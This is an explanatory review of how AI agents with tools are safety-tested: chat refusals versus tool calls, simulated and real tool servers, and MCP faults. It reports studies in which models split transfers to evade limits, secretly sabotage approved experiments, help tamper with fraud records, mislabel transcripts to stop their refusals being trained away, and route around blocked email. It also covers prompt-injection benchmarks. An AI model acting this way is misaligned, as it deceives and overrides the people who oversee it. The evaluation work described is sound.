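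The scored text is the model's message after its last tool call, so in some of the 211 runs the model may have fetched the records, recognised the problem and then withheld them. The tool-encouraging prompt comes close to instructing the model to act in this order. Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge the possibility but count the call as a violation, because a query takes effect as soon as it runs. This rule is clearly right for a refund, since a later apology doesn't return the $250, but it is more debatable for a lookup whose result never leaves the company.

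A model that never refuses would score 0% for refusals combined with forbidden calls, however many forbidden calls it made, so that score would not show that a model is safe. DeepSeek V3.2 comes close to this in the table, with a rate of 1%, but it made a forbidden call in half its runs and revealed personal details in almost a quarter.

Under the neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no forbidden call in 80% of its runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the other models, but in 74% of its runs it called no tool at all. Among runs with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden calls in only 11% to 24%. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude's advantage comes mainly from avoiding tools. This seems too strong, because making no call is often the correct response in scenarios built around forbidden requests. Excluding those runs removes much of the good behaviour along with any mere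 reluctance to use tools. Comparing how often each model uses its tools on legitimate requests would help to separate the two.

Cartagena and Teixeira hypothesize that safety training mostly rewards good text and so only partly affects the choice of a tool. They say that only a study of the models' internals could confirm this. Some of the recorded reasoning suggests another possibility, that the model relies on the tools to block improper calls. In one run, Claude identified the user's manipulation, decided not to cooperate, and then requested four production credentials, reasoning that the tools had their own access controls. A rough keyword classification put 222 of Claude's 254 examined failures in the same group. The controls did exist in that run and blocked the calls, but the same calls would have succeeded in the runs without enforcement. A tester may therefore partly be measuring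 what a model assumes about the server behind the schema.

### The same request in chat and with tools

In *Mind the GAP*, the refusal and the call come from one run in which the model has tools. The study therefore can't show whether a refusal in an ordinary chat test predicts what the model will do as an agent. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, tested this directly. (They describe *Mind the GAP* as having posed each request twice, once in plain chat, but Cartagena and Teixeira report only runs with tools.)

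The 2,304 prompts cover finance, healthcare, education and law. They come in groups of three with the same underlying request: one in plain chat, one with five tools available, and one with the same tools and a more insistent or manipulative user. Half of the requests are harmful, which gives 384 harmful groups per model. A program checks the model's tool calls against 20 rules, such as a ban on trades without an approval ticket, but the calls are not executed. Another model, Claude Opus 5, classifies each text reply as a refusal or not.

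The main measure is the share of requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call when tools were available. Qwen3-14B refused about 289 of the 384 requests in chat, and about 150 of those (52%) led to an unsafe call under the ordinary prompt with tools. With the insistent user, the share rose to 66%, the highest figure in the study. The other four models had rates between 10% and 35%, and among them the insistent wording made a noticeable difference only for Mistral.

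The published rates also make it possible to work out what happened to the requests that a model did not refuse in chat. These are the figures for the ordinary prompt with tools, with the last column calculated from the others and the overall rate of unsafe calls:

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call after a chat refusal | Unsafe call without a chat refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
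| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Command-R-7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |

All five models made unsafe calls less often after refusing the request in chat. The difference was small for Qwen and about a factor of two for Llama. So a chat refusal helps predict how a model will handle the same request as an agent, but far less than the wording of the refusal suggests.

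Some of the gap may also come from the prompts. The chat prompts don't mention tools, while the others name specific ones, so the wording differs as well as the tool access. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't attribute the remaining failures to tool access specifically, but elsewhere they call the failure intrinsic to the tool setting, which this design can't establish. Explicit safety instructions in the system prompt reduced Gemma's rate from 25% to 3% and Qwen's from 63% to 39%.

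### What the internal measurements explain

Because all five models have open weights, Gupta and colleagues could also look for an internal cause. They recorded each model's activations at the point where it begins its output and averaged them separately over harmful and benign chat prompts. They then scaled the difference between the two averages to length one, which gives a direction r = (μ_harmful − μ_benign)/‖μ_harmful − μ_benign‖. For any prompt with activation vector h, they call the dot product h·r the refusal activation, because earlier research had found that a direction of this kind controls refusal in chat models.

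The measured value was lower with tools than in chat for four of the models, with no clear change in Llama. In all five, lower values predicted unsafe calls. The area under the curve for these predictions was between 0.76 and 0.86, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A developer could perhaps use low values as a warning signal.

The weaker signal is a much less complete explanation of the unsafe calls. If it caused them, restoring it should prevent them. Resetting the signal to its value on the matching chat prompt and letting the model continue prevented 13% of unsafe calls in Llama, 20% in Mistral, 24% in Qwen and 34% in Command-R. It prevented 90% in Gemma, but that figure comes from a small number of unsafe calls. In most of the prevented cases, the model made no call. Of the calls that the models still made, 80% to 96% were unsafe. The direction therefore seems to affect whether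 a model makes a call more than whether the call is safe.

There is also some doubt about what the direction represents. Removing it made Command-R, Mistral and Llama refuse harmful chat requests less often, as expected, but made Qwen and Gemma refuse more often. Strengthening it enough to eliminate nearly all unsafe calls either removed most legitimate tool use or made much of the output unusable.

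### One task in which only the tools change

*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) avoids the problem of changing prompts by keeping the prompts, policy and system instructions the same whether or not the model has a transfer tool. The scenarios involve bank transfers with a limit of $1,000 per transaction and a ban on splitting a larger sum to get around it. In the two conditions with the tool, the simulated bank either blocks forbidden transfers or records them and lets them through. Two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, each received 50 prompts of each of five kinds in all three conditions, for a total of 1,500 runs.

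Without the tool, Llama never gave advice that broke the policy. With it, Llama attempted or completed forbidden transfers in 63% of plain requests and 85% of requests that described the transfer as an internal adjustment. For Mistral, the corresponding rates were 0% and 76%. In one example, the model refused to transfer $2,000 without the tool, but made two transfers of $1,000 with it. The shop's agent could split a $250 refund in the same way.

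The two conditions measure different things, however. A model without a transfer tool can break the policy only by giving bad advice, so its rate of forbidden transfers is zero by design. Part of the jump to 85% comes from counting transfers instead of advice. In their abstract, Yu and colleagues also credit both models with perfect compliance in text, but Mistral's advice broke the policy in 2% of the requests that invoked authority and in 18% of those that required arithmetic or described an emergency. In the emergency cases, its rate with the tool was also 18%, so there was no gap between the two conditions.

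Yu and colleagues also conclude that counting only completed transfers underestimates the risk. They base this on Llama's results on the arithmetic prompts, where it attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of 100 runs and completed one in 41%. The principle is sound, since a blocked attempt leaves the accounts unchanged. But 41 is exactly half of 82, and the 100 runs appear to combine 50 in which the bank blocked forbidden transfers with 50 in which it didn't. If so, the difference reflects only the share of runs with blocking. Cartagena and Teixeira's data are better evidence. When their monitoring program blocked forbidden calls, the models attempted them about as often as before, while runs that revealed personal details became 6 to 31 percentage points less frequent under the neutral prompt.

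Using a single task makes violations easy to define but limits how far the results generalise. They cover one rule, one kind of action and two fairly old models, which already differed completely on the plain requests. They show that access to a tool can greatly change a model's behaviour, but not how large the effect is for refunds, medical records or newer models.

### Whether safer chat models make safer agents

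Tool access can make a model harder or easier to misuse, depending on the attack. In *AJAR*, Dou and Yang (2026) found that giving a small model tools lowered the success rates of two multi-turn attacks, from 91% to 78% and from 76% to 55.5%, but raised the success rate of a third from 51% to 56%.

Even if chat tests misjudge the level of risk, they could still help a company choose between models, as long as the safer model in chat is also the safer agent. The defence of the questionnaire relies on this correlation, but Gupta and colleagues' five models offer little support for it. The rank correlation between how often they refuse in chat and how rarely they make unsafe calls is about −0.1, though five models are too few to conclude much.

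*ASTRA* (2025), a larger comparison by researchers at the software company Intuit, tests whether an agent follows rules specific to its job, rather than whether it avoids actions that would be wrong in any job. It has ten simulated scenarios, including a coding assistant and a customer service assistant, and uses eight manipulation techniques to try to make the agent break its rules. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents break rules in unexpected ways*, the researchers tested 13 open models, which scored from below 0.40 to about 0.89, and a model's size did not predict how well it did.

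The researchers compared these scores with two other measures. The scores correlated negatively with resistance to general jailbreak prompts, though co-author Itay Hazan described the correlation to Help Net Security as low. He suspects that training a model heavily on one kind of safety can degrade another, but calls this "only an assumption". The scores correlated moderately with results on a test of how well models follow policies in chat. Help Net Security gives no coefficients. With 13 models, a correlation must be above about 0.55 or below about -0.55 to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level, so a low negative correlation is compatible with no relationship.

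The comparison suggests that the content of a chat test matters as well as the form of its output. Refunding $250 is not harmful in itself and is forbidden only because this shop has a limit, so a model that refuses every request for a weapon has no general reason to refuse the refund. A chat test about following such limits is probably more informative about the refund agent than one about dangerous requests, even though the model produces only text in both.

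### What a text refusal supports

If a model refuses a request in chat, the tester can infer that it can recognise the request as one to refuse, at least in that wording. The tester can also lower their estimate of how likely the model is to carry out the same request as an agent, by about a sixth to a half on Gupta and colleagues' figures, but cannot conclude that the agent will refrain. A refusal at the end of an agent's run is even weaker evidence, because the agent may already have made the forbidden call.

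Failing a text test is probably better evidence of how a model will act with tools than passing one. In all five models that Gupta and colleagues tested, requests that the model did not refuse in chat led to more unsafe tool calls than requests it refused. An inexpensive chat test can therefore be a reasonable way to find problems early, even though passing it doesn't show that an agent is safe to use.

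The shop can fix much of this with almost no extra work by using the paired test with and without approval, which already includes the schema for `issue_refund` and scores calls separately from text. None of this requires a payment server. Cartagena and Teixeira used simulated tools, Gupta and colleagues never executed the calls, and the bank in the transfer study was a Python program. These are all context-mode tests. They show that the form of the output changes the result, but not what a real server would have done with the calls or how much a deployed agent's harness would have changed them.

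## Simulating the tools' replies

Every step an agent takes after calling a simulated tool depends on how closely the reply matches what the real service would have returned.

### Three kinds of simulated tool

Testers simulate tools with recorded replies, simple code that keeps state, or another language model that plays the tool. All three can handle the calls the tester expected, but the agent may make other calls. In the shop's test, for example, the tester might expect the agent to look up an order by its number, but the agent might search by the customer's email address instead.

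A shop's customer service agent may run a search that has no recorded reply. The tester can then make the tool return an error, return the closest recorded reply, or end the run. An error may lead the agent to conclude that the shop has no such customer, and the closest reply may describe someone else's order. Ending the run avoids inventing a reply, but the results then leave out agents that take unusual routes. Recorded replies also don't change when the agent acts, so an order still looks unrefunded after the agent has refunded it.

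Simple code can hold the orders in memory and update them, so after a $100 refund on a $250 order, the next lookup shows $150 left to refund. The same calls in the same sequence always produce the same replies, which makes a failure easy to reproduce. But the code contains only the rules its programmer thought of. If the programmer didn't write an email search, the agent gets an error where the real server would have found the order.

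A language model can write a plausible reply to almost any tool call after reading the tool's description, the history of the run and the new call. But it may invent an order for an email address that doesn't exist, or show the full $250 as refundable after the agent has already refunded $100. Testers can combine the approaches, as OpenAI did when it gave its tool simulator recorded calls and a copy of the code.

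### ToolEmu and what its 68.8% means

Safety testers have used language models to simulate tools since ToolEmu, which Ruan, Dong and colleagues introduced in 2023. Because a language model writes the tools' replies, testers can try an agent on a banking or email tool without building a working copy of it. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) cites ToolEmu's findings that even the safest agent failed in 23.9% of cases and that people judged 68.8% of the flagged failures they checked to be real risks.

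The remaining 31.2% of ToolEmu's alarms were wrong. The share of safe runs that ToolEmu wrongly flags is a different figure, which could be much lower or higher. Suppose a similar system flags 100 runs, 69 of them correctly, and misses no failures. If the tester made 200 runs, 131 were safe and the system wrongly flagged 31 of those, or 24%. If the tester made 1,000 runs, 931 were safe and the same 31 false alarms are 3% of them.

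The 68.8% also doesn't measure how many failures the system missed, because people checked only the flagged ones. If a simulated tool let too many mistakes pass without consequences, the system would flag few failures, and all of them might be real. For the same reason, we can't correct the safest agent's 23.9% by multiplying it by 0.688. That calculation, which gives about 16%, is valid only if the system missed no failures and its flags were as reliable for this agent as for the others.

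### Prepared replies in OASIS

Newer benchmarks often avoid having a language model improvise the tools' replies during a run. In *How Brittle is Agent Safety?*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025) present OASIS, a set of 375 harmful and 60 harmless tasks with 53 general-purpose tools, such as web search and a command line. They prepared the tools' outputs for each task in advance and refined them by hand. During a run, the software loads these outputs and picks the one that matches the agent's query. Earlier outputs remain available to later calls, so the agent can work through several steps that depend on earlier ones.

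Each task has a reference sequence of tools, with a label for every harmful step. In one setup, Ma and colleagues let the agent choose its own tools. In the other, they supplied the correct tool for each step and the agent only had to fill in the arguments. Qwen3-235B-Thinking refused 27% of harmful tasks when it chose its own tools and 70% when it was given the correct ones. Ma and colleagues think the difference arises because the effort of planning suppresses the model's caution.

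They also found that several models seemed safer on tasks that needed more steps. They attribute this to the models losing track of the task and the scoring counting some of these failures as refusals. A simulated tool can cause the same scoring error. If an agent makes a reasonable call and the tool has no suitable reply, the agent may give up, and the test may record a refusal. Anyone using prepared replies should therefore count the calls that matched none of them and report those runs separately.

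### Tools with a state in memory

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) uses coded tools instead. In its 1,072 scenarios, another model plays a user who pressures the agent to overstep its authority. Each scenario lists the tools it needs by role, such as looking things up, taking safe actions or taking actions that cross a boundary. The tools never contact a real service; they change a state held in memory and return invented observations based on it.

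In one scenario, an agent handles building permits. A summary lists a building as having passed all its inspections, but the records show a fire-safety inspection is still open. The agent looks up the records, and the tool returns the open inspection. Under pressure from the user, the agent writes that it found no discrepancy, and on the next turn it closes the permit. The tool accepts the change, updates the state and records a forbidden action.

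This is clear evidence that the model ignored a warning it had received, but not that the city would have issued a bad permit, since a real permit system might refuse to close a file with an open inspection. The tools' fixed roles are another limitation. A program can count calls to forbidden tools very reliably, but it misses harm that an agent causes through a tool on the safe list. Jia and colleagues therefore also have a language model judge the whole run.

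Across 12 models and 25,728 runs, the judge marked an average of 47.1% as unsafe. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were below 10%, and Llama 3.3 70B was above 80%. These differences are large enough that they would remain even with considerable judging error. Smaller differences are less reliable, because two people who labelled the same run agreed only 80% of the time, and individual human labels matched the main judge's 78% of the time. When Li and colleagues ran 12 models on four other agent-safety benchmarks, they found no sign that the rankings agreed (Kendall's W was 0.10, where 1 is complete agreement). The tools are only one possible cause of this disagreement, because the benchmarks also cover different risks.

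GPT-5.4 wrote most of the scenarios by expanding the human-written examples, and it also built the tools, simulated the user and served as the main judge. If it is wrong about how permit systems work, the same error could appear in all four places. Human reviewers looked at 160 generated scenarios and gave passing marks in 96% of their judgments, but they rated whether the tools suited the task, not whether the tools behaved like an existing system. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their environments can't fully reproduce the unreliability of real tools. They propose adding controlled failures to the simulator, then moving selected scenarios to test versions of real applications.

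### Petri, where one model plays the tools and the user

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes an open-source tool that needs no code for each scenario. A researcher writes a seed instruction, which is a short description of the situation, the tools and the behaviour to look for. The test then proceeds as follows:

1. A language model called the auditor writes the system prompt for the model under test, called the target, and invents suitable tools.
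2. The auditor plays the user and sends the target a message.
3. When the target calls a tool, the auditor writes the reply. It can adapt to calls that the researcher never considered.
4. If the conversation leads nowhere, the auditor can return to an earlier point and try something else.
5. Another model, the judge, reads the finished transcript and scores it.

The ability to go back makes Petri efficient at finding failures, but a failure found after several attempts gives little information about how often the target fails on a single attempt.

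Petri depends heavily on the auditor. Early versions invented tools with vague names such as `analyze_documents`, and Anthropic had to steer the auditor towards familiar ones, such as web search and email. Anthropic warns that the auditor may not simulate complex software or large calculations well. In its tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro was a particularly unreliable auditor. It confused its own role with the target's about 10% of the time, and about 30% of its transcripts contained at least one malformed tool call.

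Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and measures to make the tests look more realistic. Anthropic has since transferred the project to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that develops evaluation software. Petri's third version has an add-on called Dish, which runs the target with its real system prompt and harness. This removes one source of error, but the harness's tool calls still need replies. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* also describes a filter, off by default, that screens the auditor's output for realism.

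### Sabotage and fraud in simulated companies

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, used Petri to look for serious failures in recent models. The study comes from researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and two other organisations. They thought of situations in which an agent could do harm, wrote them up as simulated deployments and read the transcripts. To estimate frequencies in three of the scenarios, they ran each one 20 times per model and had GPT-5.5 classify the results. They report four kinds of failure:

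- Covert sabotage. An AI research agent objects to an experiment that its team has approved. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the work in 11 of 20 runs and Kimi K2.6 in one. Ten other models never did so in 200 runs, though many intervened openly without permission.
- Help with fraud. A founder who is closing his company asks an agent on his laptop to tidy up the records of a suspicious payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 tampered with records in all 20 runs and GPT-5.5 in 13. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash never did.
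- False labels. A model has to label transcripts in which another model refused an instruction on ethical grounds. When the prompt said that correct labels would serve to train such refusals away, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of 90 calls. When the prompt reversed the consequence, the rate fell to 3.3%.
- Coaching a whistleblower. An agent at an AI company finds evidence of a misleading safety claim, and the software blocks its attempt to email outsiders. In one transcript, Claude Opus 4.5 then gave a hesitant employee the evidence and drafted a question for her to post outside the company. The researchers had no reliable way to count such coaching. Direct leaks by the agent itself occurred in at most 3 of 20 runs for any model.

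Lynch and colleagues call these results "early warning signs" and say the results are not real incidents. They think developers should measure and reduce such failures before giving agents more authority. They say that how much a transcript should change anyone's view of deployment depends on whether a similar situation could plausibly arise and whether the model would behave the same way outside the test. They list unrealistic instructions and tools among the differences that may affect behaviour. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of its 20 sabotage runs that it might be in an evaluation.

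The researchers advise against ranking the models. Twenty runs can show that a behaviour recurs, but a model with no failures in 20 could still have a true failure rate of up to about 16%, at 95% confidence. They also adjusted the scenarios while testing particular models, so a low rate for another model may only mean that they never found the version that would have affected it.

In the sabotage scenario, the target, Gemini, saw simulated chat messages, files and logs of a three-hour training run. The transcripts show what Gemini chose to do with that information, but not whether a real training system would have accepted the change or whether another safeguard would have caught it. Lynch and colleagues also mention a real case, in which an agent published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code. This makes it harder to dismiss agentic misalignment as a product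 of simulation, although one case doesn't show how often it happens.

One of their experiments raises a question about Petri. They asked the auditor to label the target's behaviour after each run, and told it that a truthful label would lead to training against the target's refusal. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the wrong label in all ten of its runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in seven, while GPT-5.4 never did. These wrong labels don't directly undermine the frequency estimates, which come from a separate judge. But the auditor also writes the tools' replies, and if the consequences of a result can influence its labels, they might also influence those replies, which would be much harder to detect.

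### Two hundred refunds, fifty at a time

Even with an impartial simulator, a small difference from the real service can turn a failure into a pass. Suppose the shop requires its agent to check whether it has already refunded an order before paying again. There were 200 refunds this month, and the real payment service's `list_refunds` tool returns them 50 at a time. Each reply includes a `next_page` value, which the agent has to send back to get the next 50.

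A customer asks for a $60 refund on an order that the shop already refunded last week. The earlier refund is number 137 on a list that shows 50 entries per page, so it is on the third page. The agent calls `list_refunds` once, finds no earlier refund on the first page and pays the $60 again. To find it, the agent would have had to notice `next_page` and make at least two more calls.

The tester's simulated tool is a few lines of code that return the whole list. In the test, the same agent makes the same single call, receives all 200 entries, finds the earlier refund at number 137 and declines to issue another, so it passes. Even a state check on the simulated accounts would show no second payment. If earlier refunds are equally likely to be anywhere on the list, this agent would catch every duplicate in the test but only 25% (50 in 200) with the real service.

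Recorded replies would reproduce the first page correctly. But if the recorded agent stopped there, a better agent's request for page two would have no recorded reply, and the test would penalise the better agent. A language model playing the tool might return 50 entries and a `next_page` value, but it would then have to invent three more pages without repeating an entry or omitting number 137. Coded tools are simple to fix once somebody knows that the real service uses pages, which the tester who wrote the code evidently didn't.

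### Checking a simulated tool against the real one

A tester can find many such faults before testing any agent, by sending calls directly to the simulated tool:

- To find contradictory replies, request the same fact in two ways. Look up an order by its number, then find it in the customer's order history, and compare the amounts. If a language model plays the tool, repeat the same call several times as well.
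- To find lost state, make a change and read it back. Refund $40, check the balance, make 20 unrelated calls and check it again. A refund that the tool refused should leave the balance unchanged.
- To find tools that never fail, send calls that ought to fail, such as a refund for an order that doesn't exist. Then count the errors, delays and incomplete replies in a log of the real service and see whether the simulated tool produces them about as often. Without them, the test can't show how the agent copes with a failed payment.
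- To find differences that nobody thought to look for, take calls from that log, give the simulated tool the same starting data and compare its replies with the real ones. The number of entries, the names of the fields and the error codes should match. This check would expose the paging fault at once, because one reply has 50 entries and the other has 200.

The comparison with logged replies is the most valuable of these because it doesn't depend on the tester's idea of how the service works. It requires an existing service and logs that the tester is allowed to use, so it can't be used for most invented scenarios.

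Testers can also compare whole runs. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, ran a realism test much like OpenAI's. A judge model was given pairs of transcripts, one from a Petri test of a coding agent and one from real use, and picked the more realistic one. With ordinary Petri, it picked the simulated run 4.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When the auditor could use real system prompts, tool definitions and code, it picked the simulated run 32.8% of the time. The main comparison used 50 simulated runs and 25 real ones, all from the first author's own work.

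The added realism did not significantly change how often the target, Claude Sonnet 4.5, cheated on its programming tasks. In one scenario examined more closely, it made the judge less likely to flag the simulated run as too tidy, but slightly more likely to flag inconsistencies in the tools' results. Kissane and colleagues suspect that the richer environments were harder for the auditor to keep track of.

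A judge that reads transcripts can only notice replies that look wrong. A complete list of 200 refunds looks normal to anyone who doesn't know that the real service sends 50 at a time. To estimate how many failures a simulation misses, a tester has to use the real server software to rerun a random sample of the tests that passed in simulation, not only those that failed.

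## Running the agent against real tool servers

If the tester runs the shop's own server software, `list_refunds` returns 50 entries at a time, whether or not the tester knew about that limit. A protocol-level test can therefore reveal faults that nobody thought to simulate. But the tester has to start the servers, fill them with records and clean up after every run.

### From fresh records to reset

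For the customer who wants $250 back, the test has seven steps.

1. Start fresh servers with known records. The tester starts the version of the server software that the shop uses in production and loads a test database. It holds the customer, the $250 order, an open ticket and about 200 earlier refunds.
2. Write down the required end state before the run. Here there should be no new refund on the order, the ticket should be waiting for a human colleague, and every other record should be unchanged.
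3. Connect the agent as deployed. It keeps its harness, instructions, model settings and approval rules, and its test account has the same permissions as the production account. Only the addresses and credentials differ, so that no call reaches a live service.
4. Run the task. A person, a script or a second language model has to play the customer.
5. Save the trajectory, together with the raw messages between client and server. A harness may shorten a reply before the model receives it, and the model's input alone won't reveal this.
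6. Inspect the final state directly in the database, through access that the agent doesn't have.
7. Reset. The tester deletes the servers and their data and starts again from the same records. Otherwise a refund from one run would still be there in the next, and the agent might decline to pay only because of it.

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes an open-source system that automates these steps. For each run, a program called the session proxy starts a new process for every MCP server the task needs, loads the starting records into it, and passes the agent's calls to the servers. Every server has three extra tools for loading the records, reporting what changed and shutting the server down, which the proxy uses and hides from the agent. Each run has its own processes, so many runs can go on at once without affecting one another. The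 proxy shuts these processes down even when a run crashes. A second model plays the customer and gives details such as a booking number only when the agent asks.

ThinkingBox is a good example of the procedure, but its published results cover less than a test of a deployed agent would. Its servers work, but they exist only for the benchmark and hold invented records. The models also run in ThinkingBox's own agent loop, so the results can't include faults in a real airline's server or a product's harness. Expired logins and dropped connections are unlikely too, because the proxy starts the servers as local processes. The shop could use the same framework with its own server, but it would have to add the three extra tools or find another way to restore the database.

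### Why the records count for more than the report

Microsoft's main example is a false report of this kind. A travel company's agent says it has added a customer's request for a quiet hotel room, but the booking's special requests field is still empty.

An agent's report can also be false when the model has done nothing wrong. Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers*, studied 833 GitHub discussions of faults. In some, the server reported success although the tool had failed. If `issue_refund` did this, the agent would tell the customer in good faith that the money was on its way. The state check would fail the run, and the trajectory would show that the fault was in the server.

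A state check detects only the changes it was written to detect, though. Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, gives an example from AgentDojo, a benchmark for indirect prompt injection. In this kind of attack, an attacker plants instructions in content that the agent reads while it works. AgentDojo decides whether an attack succeeded by examining the state of the mailboxes, calendars and files afterwards. Owiredu-Ashley tested a defence that removes dangerous tools from the agent's list. On GPT-4o mini, the benchmark's attack success rate fell from 40% to 0%. But in one of the roughly 55 runs with the defence, the agent passed the attacker's content to an outside address through a tool the defence had left in place. The benchmark recorded that run as a successful defence because it checked only for an email.

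ThinkingBox's main check would probably have caught this. It compares a hash of the final database with a hash of the expected one. A hash is a short code computed from the data, and in practice it changes whenever any of the data changes. Any unexpected record, including a refund on somebody else's order, therefore fails the run. But harmless differences can fail it too. If the agent writes a note on the ticket in its own words, the hash changes unless the test standardises or ignores such text. As a compromise, the shop could compare all payment records exactly and check only the status of the ticket.

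### Rules about the order of steps

Testers disagree about whether to check the agent's steps as well as its result. Microsoft advises against requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls, because an agent might read the ticket first, skip an unnecessary lookup or repeat a lookup after a temporary error, and still complete the task.

Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026) test the order in which an agent reads its sources in *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, a paper from the carmaker BMW and the cloud company Amazon Web Services (AWS). One of their agents looks for the cause of failures in cloud systems. They require it to read the description of the system before the error logs, because several services produce similar error messages and an agent that starts with the logs may form the wrong hypothesis.

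Both positions make sense for the cases they address. For the cloud agent, the order of steps is a means to a better diagnosis, so testing the diagnosis itself would be fairer to an agent that found another way to reach it. But sometimes the order is itself a requirement. Suppose the shop requires the agent to verify a customer's identity before paying a refund. If the correct refund goes to the right person, the payment records look the same whether or not the agent checked first, so only the trajectory shows whether it did. Microsoft also allows for this, and uses tool calls as evidence where a task requires or forbids a particular action.

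### What still needs a judge

Some requirements can't be checked by looking at the database. For example, a hotel can't guarantee a quiet room, so the travel agent has to tell the customer that the request depends on availability, which it can word in many acceptable ways. ThinkingBox gives the reply to a judge model and asks only whether it states this condition, yes or no. The shop could use the same method to check whether the agent told the customer that a colleague still had to approve the $250.

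A judge that grades the whole run has a harder task. Owiredu-Ashley had three models grade 188 AgentDojo runs on a seven-level scale of harm. The levels depend on whether an action was reversible, whether it affected other people and whether it gave someone new access. The top level is for a chain of harmful actions that become more severe. He compared the models' grades with those of a program that applied the same scale by fixed rules. The models matched the program exactly in 86% to 97% of runs, but all three graded every such chain below the top level, apparently because they graded the worst single action and didn't connect it with what followed. The published percentages imply only about three chains, so this is a reason for caution more than a measured error rate. The program can also be wrong, since one researcher wrote its rules.

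### Faults that need a working server

The quiet-room request could fail in a simulation too. Other failures come from the connection between the agent and its tools, so a test has to include that connection to find them. Two studies of bug reports describe these faults. Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software*, examined 407 reports from projects that provide MCP servers and assigned 419 labels to the faults in them. They also surveyed 41 people who work with MCP. Owotogbe and colleagues surveyed 55 developers of MCP servers.

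The table shows how the main kinds of fault might appear in the refund test. The two studies classify faults differently, so the last two columns correspond only roughly.

| Fault | In the refund test | Labels in Taraghi and colleagues, of 419 | Developers in Owotogbe and colleagues who had met it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication | The agent's credential has expired, and the server rejects its calls | 8 | 55% |
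| Permissions | The agent's account can do more than the shop intended, or less | 11 | 40% |
| Unusable replies | A list is too long for the model's input, or a field has the wrong format | 18 | 67% |
| Timing | The harness stops waiting before the payment service answers | 16 | 44% |
| Mismatched connections | Host and server expect different message formats or protocol versions | 13 | 36% |
| Sessions | Data from one customer's conversation appears in another's | 3 | 36% |

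The counts show that these faults occur in real software, but they aren't failure rates. Both studies used public bug reports that developers had closed, and Owotogbe and colleagues chose projects with many reported faults. Permission faults may also be rarer in public reports than in practice because companies find them in private audits. Among developers who had encountered a permission fault, 73% rated it major or critical.

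Only 17 of the 419 labels (4%) concern the language model. People usually report bugs to a server project when they suspect the server, so 4% is not a reliable estimate of the share of agents' failures that models cause. The labels do show how much can go wrong in parts that a context-mode test leaves out.

Both groups collected their data in 2025, before the July 2026 revision of MCP removed the opening exchange between client and server. Faults in that exchange should become rarer as software moves to the new version. In the meantime, old clients will try to connect to new servers, which could cause new mismatches.

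A late reply from a tool can cause a failure even when each part of the system responds reasonably to the information it has. Suppose a customer is owed $60 and the agent calls `issue_refund`. The payment service takes 20 seconds, but the harness stops waiting after 15 and reports a timeout to the model. The model tries again, and the customer receives $120 because both refunds go through. A simulated tool that replies instantly would not produce this failure. Owotogbe and colleagues describe a real case in which a browser-control tool with a fixed 15-second limit cut off an operation that only needed more time.

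Once the tester knows about the double payment, they can measure how often the model tries again by giving it a fixed context that ends with the timeout message, which takes fewer resources than repeating the full run. They needed the full run to discover that the message appears and that the first payment goes through anyway.

### A scripted model with real tools

The tester can examine many of these faults without a live model. Kohl and colleagues replace the model with a script that returns preset outputs and leave the rest of the agent in place. Software engineers call this structural testing because it checks the parts of a system and the links between them. The agent's software records every step, and a program compares the record with what should have happened.

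For the refund, the script would return a call to `issue_refund` with the order number and the amount 250. The harness would process the call as usual and send it to the real test server. The tester could then check whether the server refuses, whether the full refusal reaches the model's next input, and whether the harness contacts a supervisor when it should. The script produces the same call every time, incurs no model fees, and takes only as long as the server needs. It could also repeat the $60 refund after a timeout to test whether the server recognises the second request as a duplicate.

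This method shows whether the server enforces the $100 limit, but not how likely the model is to make the call.

A script can also bring the agent to a particular point and then hand over to the real model. Kohl and colleagues did this with an agent that helps drivers. The script greeted the driver, requested a scan of the car and looked up the customer. The real model took over when the driver asked for winter tyres, and the test checked whether the model booked the right appointment. Such a test resembles one with a fixed context, but the agent's software has carried out the earlier tool calls, so the tester doesn't have to invent their results.

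Kohl and colleagues test in layers, starting with many quick tests of single components, then tests of how the components work together, and finally a few runs of the whole agent. A new version of the agent has to pass each layer before it reaches the next, more expensive one. They report that this made failures easier to trace and tests cheaper to run, but acknowledge that these are qualitative observations from their own projects and that a proper comparison would need a large study. Some of their tests also replace the tools, which makes them context-mode tests regardless of the surrounding software. For example, they feed the cloud agent invented error logs so that they don't have to break a real system.

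### Checks on the server alone

A still narrower test leaves out the agent. The tester's program sends MCP messages straight to the server, some correct and some with an expired credential, a missing field or an unsupported version. It then inspects the replies and the records. The program can check whether the server enforces the shop's $100 limit just by sending a refund request for $250 with the agent's own credential.

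In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) applied such checks to servers on the public internet. Working alone with his own software, he confirmed 640 MCP servers in July 2026 and tested 414 of them. He reports 68 vulnerabilities serious enough to disclose to maintainers.

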